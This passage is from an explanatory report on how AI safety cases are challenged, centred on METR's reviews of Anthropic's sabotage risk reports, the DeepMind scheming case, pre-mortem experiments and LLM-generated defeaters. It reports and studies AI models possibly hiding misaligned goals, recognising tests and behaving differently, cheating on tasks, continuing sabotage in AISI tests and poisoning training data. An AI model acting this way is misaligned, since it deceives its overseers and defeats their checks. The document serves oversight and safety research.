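CrowdStrike is relevant to the first of these because its product had worked before the faulty update. The other three are harder to demonstrate with a past software failure, but a scenario can still test them. Suppose a product manager wants to release an update on Friday, but repeating the stealth tests would take until the following Wednesday. The challengers can ask who is able to refuse, whether that person has ever done so, and what happened afterwards. A written policy alone is not evidence that people follow it.

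Close reading also showed that the case lacked a measurable expiry condition. The reviewers want developers to name events that require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in test scores or a wider deployment. Some of the abilities that could invalidate the case also make a model more useful. An agent with more situational awareness can do more useful work without supervision, and understanding what people believe makes a chatbot more useful but would also help it deceive them.

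In one scenario, the company gives the model a permanent memory in the second month so that employees no longer have to repeat their instructions. The model is unchanged, so nobody thinks to reopen the safety case. But most of the awareness tests covered a single session, and the deployed system can now accumulate knowledge over hundreds. If the safety case had included an explicit condition about memory, someone would know that it needed another review.

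### Comparison with a checklist and a wider critique

A team could look for such weaknesses with much less effort by using a checklist. Barrett and colleagues published one in 2025 with 19 questions in four groups: fallacious reasoning, uncertainty about the future, uncertainty about completeness, and cognitive biases. They wrote it for a case about cyber misuse, so a gap in the checklist is not necessarily a mistake.

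In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues criticise the wider literature on frontier AI safety cases from a safety engineering perspective, but they do not assess DeepMind's case in particular. The table matches each weakness in that case with the nearest checklist question, slightly reworded, and the nearest criticism in their paper. The matches are a matter of judgement.

| Weakness in DeepMind's case | Nearest checklist question | Nearest criticism by Feakins and colleagues |
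|---|---|---|
| Undefined harm and scope | Do the authors define key terms and use them consistently? | Researchers disagree about which hazards and how much harm to include |
| No system model | Have they assessed interactions with surrounding systems? | Safety management has to start with the system and its context |
| Missing risk pathways | Have they looked beyond the risks that come to mind first? | Risk assessment should underpin the safety case |
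| Tests that do not transfer | Have they sought other interpretations of favourable evidence? | Testing is only one part of a safety argument |
| Unproven oversight | None | None |
| No evidence about the organisation | None | More capable systems may need safer organisations around them |
| No expiry condition | Do they have a plan to monitor unforeseen risks? | A safety case has to cover the system's whole life |

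The checklist would have helped most with definitions and evidence. Anyone who asked whether DeepMind had defined its key terms would soon have noticed the problem with "severe harm". The questions about surrounding systems and monitoring partly cover two other weaknesses, but a team could answer yes to both and still have no system model or expiry condition. No question covers whether human oversight works, which was one of the main weaknesses in DeepMind's case. The checklist could also prompt a team to look for less obvious risks, but someone would still have to think of the coding agent that brings down Google Cloud.

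Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI developers concentrate on showing that a finished model is safe to deploy. They contrast this with aircraft engines. Engineers test an engine before release, for example by simulating a bird strike, but their safety case also depends on their design decisions. For an AI model, those decisions might include removing information about dangerous weapons from the training data. Without evidence of such decisions, Feakins and colleagues warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do.

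Feakins and colleagues also argue that AI researchers cannot justify safety cases by their record in other industries while dropping the methods used there. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on that record, but it has less force against developers who regard safety cases as an experiment. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for frontier AI. Another critic they discuss, Ryan Greenblatt, thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. They answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so they partly agree with him.

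Their paper and the DeepMind review agree on much, including the need for a hazard log, a running record of known hazards and what the company is doing about each. This agreement is some evidence that the reviewers' complaints were not unique to one team. But both groups draw on the same engineering tradition, so they may share assumptions about how much of its practice suits AI.

In a challenge session, the group could walk through a scenario and then look up its hazard in the hazard log. If the hazard is missing, the recorder can register a defeater against the claim that the authors have identified all the relevant hazards. If it is there, the group can check whether the planned safeguard would have worked in the scenario and who accepted the remaining risk.

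## What happened when an AI developer had its safety arguments challenged

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case worked mainly from a published paper. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has let reviewers question its staff and has revised its arguments in response, so its reviews are the closest documented practice to a challenge session. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team reviews the company's risk reports, and METR, an outside research nonprofit, has reviewed several. In the four-step dialectical method, the team roughly corresponds to the internal challengers and METR to the third parties.

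### Building the 2025 pilot report

Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, its first report of this kind, on 28 October 2025. The report assesses sabotage risk, Anthropic's term for how likely Claude Opus 4 is to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own against the company's intentions. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) present it as practice, since company policy would require such a case once a model crossed a certain capability threshold. They call it a risk report instead of a safety case because it describes the existing risk without arguing that this risk is below a set level. They conclude that the risk is very low but not negligible. Anthropic (2025) gives no probability, arguing that nobody understands the routes to harm well enough to agree on one.

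In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) said that the work took about six months and filled about 60 pages. His team had planned three independent arguments: that the model is unable to commit catastrophic sabotage, that it has no intention to, and that the company would stop it in time. None was strong enough to stand alone, because models can already do considerable harm if nobody is watching them, the team could not rule out rare lapses in behaviour, and no leading developer had all the infrastructure that the third argument needed. The team therefore wrote a few dozen smaller claims and used them to argue separately against nine representative pathways to harm, including interference with safety research and theft of the model's own weights.

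The team spent most of the last several months gathering information. They asked who would see the model do something strange, whom that person would tell and how fast anyone would respond. Bowman describes this as running through what happens in many scenarios, and it meant talking to hundreds of people. In the process, the team also found a file permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that turned out to be critical in two or three pathways.

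That is a rare example of scenario questions exposing a specific, mundane weakness in a real safety case. However, it comes from one author's talk. The authors also asked the questions themselves, so the example supports using scenarios more than using independent challengers.

### What one follow-up question uncovered

METR received a draft on 20 August 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers began by asking Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions they expected the argument to depend on. Several concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. For example, METR wanted to know whether training had penalised the model for writing about deception.

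Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic acknowledges internal miscommunications that "became clear only in response to questions from METR", and says the work with METR sped up some changes to its training practices.

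The correction matters because the report treats the absence of suspicious reasoning as evidence that the model has no hidden plan. If training discourages a model from writing such reasoning, a scheming model may produce clean text too. The likelihood ratio then moves towards 1, as it did in the example of the model that concealed its skill in a cyber test.

METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers against what employees believed. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is limited evidence, but the method suits challenge sessions. Challengers could separately ask an author and an engineer who runs the system the same question, then compare their answers.

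METR's questions uncovered the error about training without a scenario. METR asked for a plain confirmation and then asked how large the effect was. A session that uses only scenarios could miss a mistake like this, so it would make sense for challengers to send the authors a list of assumptions beforehand.

### What changed in 2025 and what stayed in dispute

METR grades its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but METR judges that the conclusion still holds. A critical issue is likely to affect the conclusion, and METR found none in the pilot report.

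An earlier version of METR's 2025 review contained 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version contains 3 and 9. Anthropic's revisions account for much of the difference, although it dealt with some points in conversation or correspondence, and a few of the final issues were new. The three significant issues that remained were:

- The model might hide misaligned goals without ever putting them into words.
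- Anthropic might be overstating how well it could rule out that the model recognised its tests and behaved differently in them.
- For some pathways, mainly sabotage of safety research and poisoning of training data, the report did not explain how Anthropic had decided how complex the model's actions would need to be.

Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about whether Opus 4 could fool the assessment. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 is bad at hiding complex plans, and that to fool the assessment it would have to recognise tests across hundreds of simulated situations without ever writing anything that gave it away. METR replied that recognising a test may be simple, and that training could make the model habitually avoid writing anything revealing.

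Anthropic also reported that the model showed clear written signs of knowing it was being tested in about 5% of the conversations from an automated audit, with no significant change in behaviour. This only partly answers METR, because the figure excludes any awareness the model did not express. METR's confidence that the risk was low came partly from Opus 4's limited abilities and from experience with earlier models.

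A scenario could help to settle the third issue. An author who has to write down each step of a data-poisoning attempt, with the permissions it needs and the checks it passes, will soon find out whether it takes a few steps or many.

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review. According to Bowman, their team had access to all the same information as the authors, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. The team disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. Bowman and colleagues report that both sets of reviewers endorsed the assessed level of risk but doubted some of the argument and evidence. They largely agreed with the reviewers' concerns and thought more time could have resolved some of the disputes.

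### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 report

The next report shows more clearly what an objection can change, because METR published reviews of both the original text and Anthropic's revision. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 11 February 2026 version, and its second review of the same title (2026) covers the 3 March version. Both have an appendix listing the issues METR removed after the revision. METR (2026) recommends using the earlier review because it assesses the report as METR originally received it.

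The report is about Claude Opus 4.6 and covers eight pathways. The 2026 counts in this table are the total number of issues in the two documents, excluding those METR had already marked as resolved by private correspondence.

| Report | Significant issues, before and after | Minor issues, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot (Opus 4 and 4.1) | 6 → 3 | 17 → 9 |
| 2026 report (Opus 4.6) | 8 → 6 | 15 → 9 |

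The totals are similar, but they are little help in judging which report was better, because METR's reviewers decided what counted as one issue and how serious it was. Looking at which objections disappeared is more informative, and the next table gives a selection.

| METR's objection to the February version | Severity | In the March review |
|---|---|---|
| The argument about training considers mainly reinforcement learning, but other stages could also produce misalignment | Significant | Removed |
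| The report should specify, in testable terms, what abilities sabotage would require | Significant | Removed |
| The argument about misalignment spreading between copies works for internal use but not external use | Minor | Removed |
| The report does not explain why poisoned data would struggle to compete with ordinary data | Minor | Removed |
| The model can probably recognise artificial test scenarios | Significant | Still there |
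| Nobody measured the model's ability to reason covertly after training it to do its best at this | Significant | Still there |
| The report lacks a load-bearing claim that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale | Significant | Still there |
| The report overstates the result of a staff survey | Minor | Still there |

Most of the removed objections concerned missing explanations, loose wording or scope, which the authors could address by rewriting. Answering the first two remaining objections would take new experiments. Anthropic had six days between METR's draft review of 25 February and the revised report, although the two had corresponded since 11 February. That was enough time to repair an argument, but hardly enough to study how a model behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

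Anthropic's 2025 report included a claim about other developers that its argument depended on, along with an example of what would undermine that claim. The later report omitted the claim, and METR asked for it to be restored because Claude might have more opportunity for sabotage at a company with weaker safeguards. Timing does not explain this omission, since restoring the claim would have taken a few lines and an internal challenger could have spotted its absence by comparing the two reports.

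The revision improved METR's ratings for only one claim, that Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. METR had mostly agreed with this claim but found a significant issue with the reasoning behind it. After the objection about reinforcement learning disappeared, METR agreed outright and rated the reasoning as sufficient. METR was still uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.

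A reviewer may drop an objection even though the problem remains. METR dropped the significant issue about stating the required abilities in testable terms, but the March review still contains a complaint about a relative lack of falsifiable predictions about what long tasks the model could do. This is a reason for challenge sessions to keep the old defeater cards and record whether the authors added evidence, narrowed the claim or just deleted a sentence.

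### The survey of 16 employees

METR's second major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's ability to work autonomously. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which 0 of 16 employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. METR checked this against Anthropic's own documentation of the model and found that five of the sixteen had first answered that this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after someone followed up with them.

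The respondents may have had good reasons to change their answers, such as having misunderstood the question. METR worried that the follow-up put pressure on those who had given the inconvenient answer. Following up with all sixteen respondents in the same way would have been fairer.

A clean 0 out of 16 would not have settled much anyway. If the sixteen were a random sample, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 17% of all staff holding the opposite view:

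(1 − 0.17)¹⁶ ≈ 0.05.

And this is a limit on what employees believe, which may differ from what the model can do.

METR also brought evidence from its own tests of how long a task the models could complete. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it warned that the infrastructure and detection methods differed. The cheating was far from a coherent plan to cause harm, but it was a reason to doubt that the alignment assessment had caught everything. Apart from any impartiality, outside reviewers have the advantage that they may have tested the same system in another way.

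### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the case for it

Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It was reasonable for METR to use that evidence, but a safety case written before a model's first release could not include it.

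The problem is plainer in METR's reviews of another document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February. One section argues that there is very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this, for four main reasons:

- The argument relied on a staff survey with too few participants, coarse answer options and a questionable framing.
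- METR's earlier research had shown how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.
- Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one.
- The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In challenge-session terms, the claim was probably true but inadequately supported.

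A scenario could have exposed the fourth weakness. Suppose the model cannot replace any researcher but lets each one work three times as fast. Every statement about full automation would still be true, but the authors would have to explain why tripling the pace of research was safe.

The revision helped less here than in the sabotage report. METR expected Anthropic to update the public text, but METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) repeats the judgement that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. Authors can correct a miscounted answer in a minute, but a better survey or a different kind of evidence takes longer.

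In Assurance 2.0, an unanswered defeater removes the support from every claim above it. METR instead weighs the evidence as a whole and may fill a gap with its own knowledge. That is a sensible way to estimate risk, but a decision-maker who hears only that METR agrees could easily overestimate the strength of the safety case. The facilitator of a challenge session can avoid this by asking at the end whether the challengers believe the top-level claim, and whether they would believe it if they had read only the safety case.

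### What the internal challenge caught

The public record does not establish how many flaws the Stress-Testing team found before METR arrived. That number would be useful because a challenge session is supposed to find flaws before formal review.

The two reviews overlapped. In 2025 METR received a draft of the internal review shortly after it started, and Anthropic then revised the report over several rounds with both groups. In 2026 METR again saw a draft of the internal review. Some of METR's objections may therefore have come from the internal team, which may also be partly responsible for the fall from 23 issues to 12 in 2025. METR's lists begin with the version it received, so they would omit any problem that an internal challenger had already persuaded the authors to fix.

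The error about training pressure is the one clear exception. Anthropic says it came to light only through METR's questions. The internal reviewers had the same access as the authors, so lack of access was probably not why they missed it. They may have trusted an answer from colleagues that an outsider was more inclined to check, but this is a guess, and one example is not enough to tell how often it happens.

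In a second example, Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out a side task unnoticed, had methodological problems. Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than the company had reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. This example is harder to attribute because METR does not say who discovered the problems or when.

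With better records, a developer could estimate what both groups had missed. Suppose, with invented figures, that an internal team finds 20 flaws, an outside team working separately finds 23, and 10 are on both lists. The outsiders have found half of the internal team's flaws. If they found half of all flaws, the total is about

20 × 23 / 10 = 46.

The two lists contain 33 different flaws, so about 13 would remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Obvious flaws tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimated total too low. The calculation would also be meaningless if one team had read the other's draft, as METR had.

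Such comparisons would require a company to freeze the draft before the internal challenge, date every objection, and keep the two teams' lists apart until both had finished. This would take little extra work if the company already used defeater cards, but outsiders would spend some time rediscovering known problems.

### How independent the outside review was

Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of both sabotage reports and answered more than two dozen questions about the one on Opus 4.6. METR judged that the five redactions in that report were appropriate and that the redacted information had little influence on its conclusions. Bowman points out that METR has no financial relationship with the company.

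Even so, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the 2026 sabotage review. METR reports that it rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about training, and that this did not affect any major conclusion. It wants to limit the company's redaction rights in future. Even an unused veto can distort the public record, because readers only see the reviews that a company allowed to be published.

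Release also did not depend on the reviews. Anthropic completed the pilot report about five months after launching Opus 4, and METR began its official review of the Opus 4.6 report when the model was already public. Anthropic had less to lose from an objection than before a launch, so its willingness to revise may not carry over to a session that could delay a launch.

### The August 2026 report

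Anthropic published its next major risk report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says the report is 186 pages long and discloses an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the report disclosed that 133 million exchanges with contractors ran without Anthropic's biological-weapons filters over eleven months. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic harm and downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February.

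The missing filters show a limit of the earlier reviews. METR had examined the arguments about sabotage and automated research, neither of which depends mainly on filters against biological misuse. Reviewers can carefully examine one part of a company's case while a safeguard in another part is switched off. In a suitable scenario, someone would reach the model by an unusual route, such as a contractor's account, and the authors would have to show that the filter runs there, which a general test of its accuracy would not establish.

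The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance, was authorised to request an external review of the August report but had not done so. He thought it should at least request one next time. An optional review is easiest to skip when a report is long and the company is busy, but outside questions may be most useful then.

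### Comparable practice elsewhere

Other organisations have done parts of this. METR had already used a similar list of assumptions with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5. Under OpenAI's later guidelines for training runs, senior managers review the safety case, and outside reviewers have criticised Google DeepMind's scheming case, but neither arrangement has produced a public before-and-after record like the one for Opus 4.6.

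METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which METR itself assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. This removes the developer's motive to argue for safety, but METR then has its own conclusion to defend, which someone else would have to challenge.

Two further projects used scenarios or simulated settings to test models rather than developers' safety arguments. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's public models in 2025. The UK AISI placed models in the role of research agents inside an AI company and measured how often they would continue an act of sabotage. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time,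 and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI urges caution about these results because models increasingly recognise tests and its own tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

Challengers could bring results like these into a session. The 3% for Opus 4.6 does not refute the claim that the model lacks coherent dangerous goals, since a model may continue what is already in its context without having a lasting goal. But the authors would have to explain the figure and say how often a model could behave this way in real use before they would withdraw the claim. METR had asked for something similar, objecting that Anthropic never said how much misaligned behaviour would be incompatible with its conclusion.

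## Experiments on methods of challenge and the ways sessions fail

METR's reviews and the external review of DeepMind's case show that challengers can find serious flaws. They don't show whether a method that takes less work would have found the same ones, because nobody gave the same document to a second team that worked differently. None of the published work on AI safety cases described so far includes a controlled test of a full challenge session. But researchers have run experiments on the pre-mortem, a technique these sessions borrow, and have studied defeaters written by a language model.

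### Experiments on pre-mortems

In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington tested prospective hindsight, in which people explain a future event as if it had already happened. Participants who imagined that the event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than participants who considered that it might occur. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. Gary Klein, whose 2007 article popularised the pre-mortem, nevertheless cited the experiment as evidence that people become 30% better at identifying reasons correctly. The extra reasons a team lists may be real flaws or only guesses.

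Klein, Elizabeth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins later tested the technique in a study published in the *7th International Conference on Information Systems for Crisis Response and Management* (French, Tomaszewski and Zobel, eds., 2010). They had 178 people evaluate a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic under one of five conditions: a general critique, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a pre-mortem, or a baseline. The pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan the most, and both kinds of list reduced it more than the baseline did. According to Collins, the pre-mortem's effect was about twice that of either list.

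Veinott, Klein and Wiggins do not report that the general critique beat the baseline. This suggests that asking people to criticise a plan may do little unless they also imagine that it has failed. That is a reason to begin a challenge session by supposing that "the shutdown came too late" instead of asking "any comments on the shutdown?"

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and confidence ratings alone can't show whether they were. The participants were also students judging a plan short enough to take in at one sitting. A challenger who reads a safety case has to follow a long argument and judge technical evidence, often with its authors in the room.

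Collins adds that once the participants had proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. Confidence could also rise at the end of a challenge session, when everyone is relieved to hear how the authors will fix each problem, although nobody has fixed anything yet. It therefore makes sense for the recorder to read out the open defeaters after the authors' proposals, so that the decision-maker hears the defeaters last.

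Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, tested whether imagining any outcome would have the same effect. They gave 53 students an email from their university about a possible security breach, with instructions to change their passwords within five days. Some students imagined that this plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure, the pre-mortem group, differed from the control group in how their confidence changed. The reported effect size, d = 0.81, is large by the usual convention, but an email about passwords resembles a safety case even less than a flu plan does.

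In a second experiment, 43 students did a pre-mortem either alone or in a group. Keysor and colleagues had expected groups to lose more confidence, but found no significant difference (p = 0.77). An experiment this small would often miss a moderate difference, so it doesn't show that groups and individuals do equally well. It does give organisers a reason to take individual reading before a session seriously, because people may develop many of their doubts alone. If so, the meeting is useful mainly because the authors are there to answer.

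Gallop's thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports the experiment closest to a challenge session, a comparison of pre-mortems with brainstorming for finding risks. According to Collins, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in random teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse, and to recommend changes. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used.

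The pre-mortem teams found more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible, and they recommended better changes to the plan. They were also better at naming risks that people had missed in the real case behind the exercise. The last result is the most relevant to safety cases because it compares the teams' answers with problems that really occurred, while the other measures depend on the panel's opinion.

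The experiment still has important limits. Its 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, which makes between 17 and 25 teams, a small sample for comparing team performance. It compared the pre-mortem with brainstorming, so it doesn't show how a pre-mortem would compare with a checklist or a careful reading. The participants looked for ways a plan could go wrong, but challengers also have to notice when a correct test result doesn't support the claim above it, and none of these experiments measured that skill.

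### Reports from practice

EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed almost eight years of its own pre-mortems. It concluded that the technique draws out risks far more efficiently than other techniques and recommended it as a best practice. Teams identified up to 60 risks, and worked out how to handle them, in about half a day. That is encouraging, but it is the users' own assessment, and 60 is the highest count rather than the average. A count of risks has the same weakness as the 30% figure, because it doesn't distinguish important risks from trivial ones.

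The missile-defence review that found a risk of inadvertent launch is more striking, but it is only anecdotal evidence for the method. Barrett and colleagues retell it from another source, without saying how many similar reviews found nothing or whether the builders would have found the flaw later. A single success also doesn't show whether the reviewers found the flaw because they were less biased or because they had more time or different expertise.

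### Defeaters written by a language model

A language model can suggest defeaters before a session with little effort. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Viger and colleagues had GPT-4 write defeaters for two industrial safety cases. One case, with 317 nodes (claims and other elements of the argument), covered adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The other, with 506 nodes, covered the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, from damage.

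The model worked on nine fragments of the two cases. The prompts gave it background information, asked for generic doubts, or asked for challenges specific to the context. Rohlinger and colleagues report a total of 171 defeaters in one place and 172 in another. Their counts for the car (75) and CERN (97) add up to 172.

Each defeater was supposed to have three parts: the flaw, its location in the case and the reason it mattered. Two reviewers, who consulted domain experts, independently scored each part 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One of the model's defeaters was that the CERN case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous losses from the particle beam. It scored 2 for both the flaw and its location but only 1 for the reason, which was a broad assumption that the monitor might fail. A weaker objection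 to the machine learning in the cruise control scored 0 for location because it didn't name a claim.

Each reviewer rated the reason as good, with a score of 2, for about 70% of the 172 defeaters (120 for one reviewer and 119 for the other). But they gave the reason the same score for only 103 defeaters, or 60%. If a company had hired only one of them, the choice of reviewer would have affected which reasons it kept.

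Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For the reasons in the cruise-control case, the reviewers agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Because both gave mostly 2s, chance alone would have produced about 57%, so kappa is slightly below zero. Rohlinger and colleagues report these values:

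| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it is | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

Kappa tends to be low when most items receive the same score, so these figures may overstate the disagreement. But even the raw agreement of 60% is poor for a scale with only three levels. The result also matters for defeaters written by people. If two reviewers can't agree on whether a reason is specific, a facilitator who sorts the objections alone may discard some that a colleague would have kept.

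Rohlinger and colleagues tried to make the ratings more consistent by automating them. They used BERT, an older language model, to turn each defeater's text into numbers, and trained classifiers to predict the scores for the flaw and the reason. They trained mainly on defeaters that the reviewers had scored alike and tested on 92 that the reviewers had scored differently. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect, and an improvement in agreement of about 40%.

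Both figures are less impressive than they seem. The 0.84 appears to count a prediction as correct if it matches either reviewer, so when one reviewer gives a 1 and the other a 2, every answer except 0 would be correct. The classifier that Rohlinger and colleagues judged best overall scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with one reviewer at a time.

The improvement in agreement depends on an unusually low starting point. The test set consisted of defeaters on which the reviewers disagreed, so their agreement was mostly below chance by design, and even a poor classifier could appear to improve on it. The classifier's agreement with the reviewers stayed close to chance, except for the flaws in the cruise-control case, where kappa reached 0.34.

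It was also too lenient to work as a filter, because almost every vague defeater would get through. On the test set, it gave the top score in 169 of 184 ratings (92%), while the two reviewers did so in 55% and 68%. Rohlinger and colleagues acknowledge that their test sets are small and that the classifiers sometimes miss important domain knowledge.

A newer model than GPT-4 would probably write more specific defeaters, but people would still have to judge them. A good score doesn't show that a defeater is true or that the case's authors had overlooked it. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite Patrick Graydon, whose work suggests that a generic search for defeaters may not replace a proper safety analysis. In a challenge session, it would make sense to have the model generate a list only after the challengers have written their own. Two people could then rate the model's list separately and bring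 the defeaters they disagree on to the group.

### Groupthink and dependent challengers

A session can produce the groupthink it is meant to correct. If the most senior challenger opens by saying that the monitoring looks solid, a junior colleague with doubts about weekend staffing may decide not to mention them. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which brainstorming groups produced fewer unique ideas than people working individually, which is another reason for challengers to submit their doubts in writing before they meet.

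A safety case's authors can influence the challengers too. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers decide which parts of a case are weakest before they read the developer's opinion. In a session, the authors could withhold their list of known weaknesses until the challengers have submitted their own. Otherwise the challengers may spend the morning on problems the authors already understand and assume the rest of the case is sound.

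Challengers may also depend on the authors for their careers or for information. Someone who hopes to join the authors' team next year has a reason to be gentle, even if they report to a different manager. Having someone outside the project appoint the challengers addresses this career pressure. A challenger with no such ties still depends on the authors if the authors choose which logs and test results to show. To avoid this, challengers need direct access to the records and to people who run the system.

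If independent challengers are hard to find, the organiser may appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the case whether or not they believe the objections. The pre-mortem experiments don't compare devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, who expect the plan to fail, but a sincere dissenter seems likely to be more persistent. Someone who believes that RobotCorp's recall will fail will keep asking for the record of the drill, while a devil's advocate may stop after raising enough objections to fulfil the role. However, an official role can protect a junior employee who criticises a senior colleague's work. The organiser can get some of both advantages by using the written doubts to assign each scenario to a challenger who already had doubts about the claims it involves.

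DeepMind's reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. They call this a powerful way to counter confirmation bias in the people who wrote the safety case. This approach can also make challengers reluctant to accept a good answer, so the person who raised a defeater should not be the only one to decide whether the evidence refutes it.

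### Vivid scenarios and dull ones

If a shutdown could fail either because a model secretly copied itself to a foreign server or because an on-call list had an old telephone number, the group will probably want to discuss the copying because it makes a better story. They may also overrate its likelihood. The file permissions problem that Anthropic's team found would have been a dull way to open a scenario.

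The torpedo experiment also illustrates how easily people can reward vividness. A risk counted as high quality only if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. A risk that scored 95 for plausibility and 50 for creativity would not count, although a safety engineer might want to deal with it first. Requiring creativity is reasonable in a study of black swans, the rare and hard-to-predict events that the thesis is about, but participants in a challenge session should not have to make their objections interesting.

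One remedy is to reserve one of the three scenario slots for an ordinary failure, such as an expired certificate, a missed handover or an alert that goes to a former employee. Another is to ask, after every dramatic scenario, for the most boring way the same claim could fail. For example, if the claim is that staff can stop the tests at once, the dramatic scenario might be that an agent disables the stop command, and the boring one that the only person with the password is on a flight. The authors may never have considered the boring scenario, even after months of work on the dramatic one.

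### The polite ritual

After a few sessions, everyone may know how to get through one without trouble. The challengers raise objections that the authors can answer, the authors thank them, and the recorder closes every card. DeepMind's reviewers warn that a safety case helps people understand the risks only if the organisation uses it for that purpose and doesn't treat it as a compliance document. They recommend a no-blame culture in which people regard challenge as healthy and the organisation is the author of the case. A defeater is less likely to look like one employee's failure when the case belongs to the organisation.

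Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used pre-mortems in the US government, describe other ways an exercise can go wrong. Results may leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for a strategy. Participants may use the exercise, deliberately or not, to water down the plan, or may prolong it in a futile attempt to minimise every risk. Because of these dangers, Miller and Rosenblum held their pre-mortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record.

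A challenge session needs a record because the authors and the formal reviewers both rely on it. Gohar and colleagues also warn that poor documentation of defeaters makes it easier to game an audit and project false confidence. A compromise is to record only the defeaters, the answers and the evidence, without the speakers' names. People can then speculate freely, and serious objections stay on record after the meeting.

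To prevent endless delay, the facilitator can ask anyone who raises an objection what evidence would settle it. The answer has to be specific enough to give the authors a task they can finish, such as a surprise recall drill, rather than just "more assurance". The group should also compare the remaining risk with the acceptable level set in the safety case.

A developer could check whether a challenge session has become a ritual by planting errors in the safety case. Before the session, a person outside the group puts four errors into a copy of the case, for example by replacing a test result with one from an older model, and tells the challengers only that the copy may contain some. If they find only one of the four, the organiser has good reason to distrust the session, however lively the discussion was. This suggestion is modelled on the RobotCorp test in which a decision-maker looks for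 planted errors. Its main weakness is that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. The organiser also has to remove every planted error before the case goes to formal review.

### When a session finds nothing

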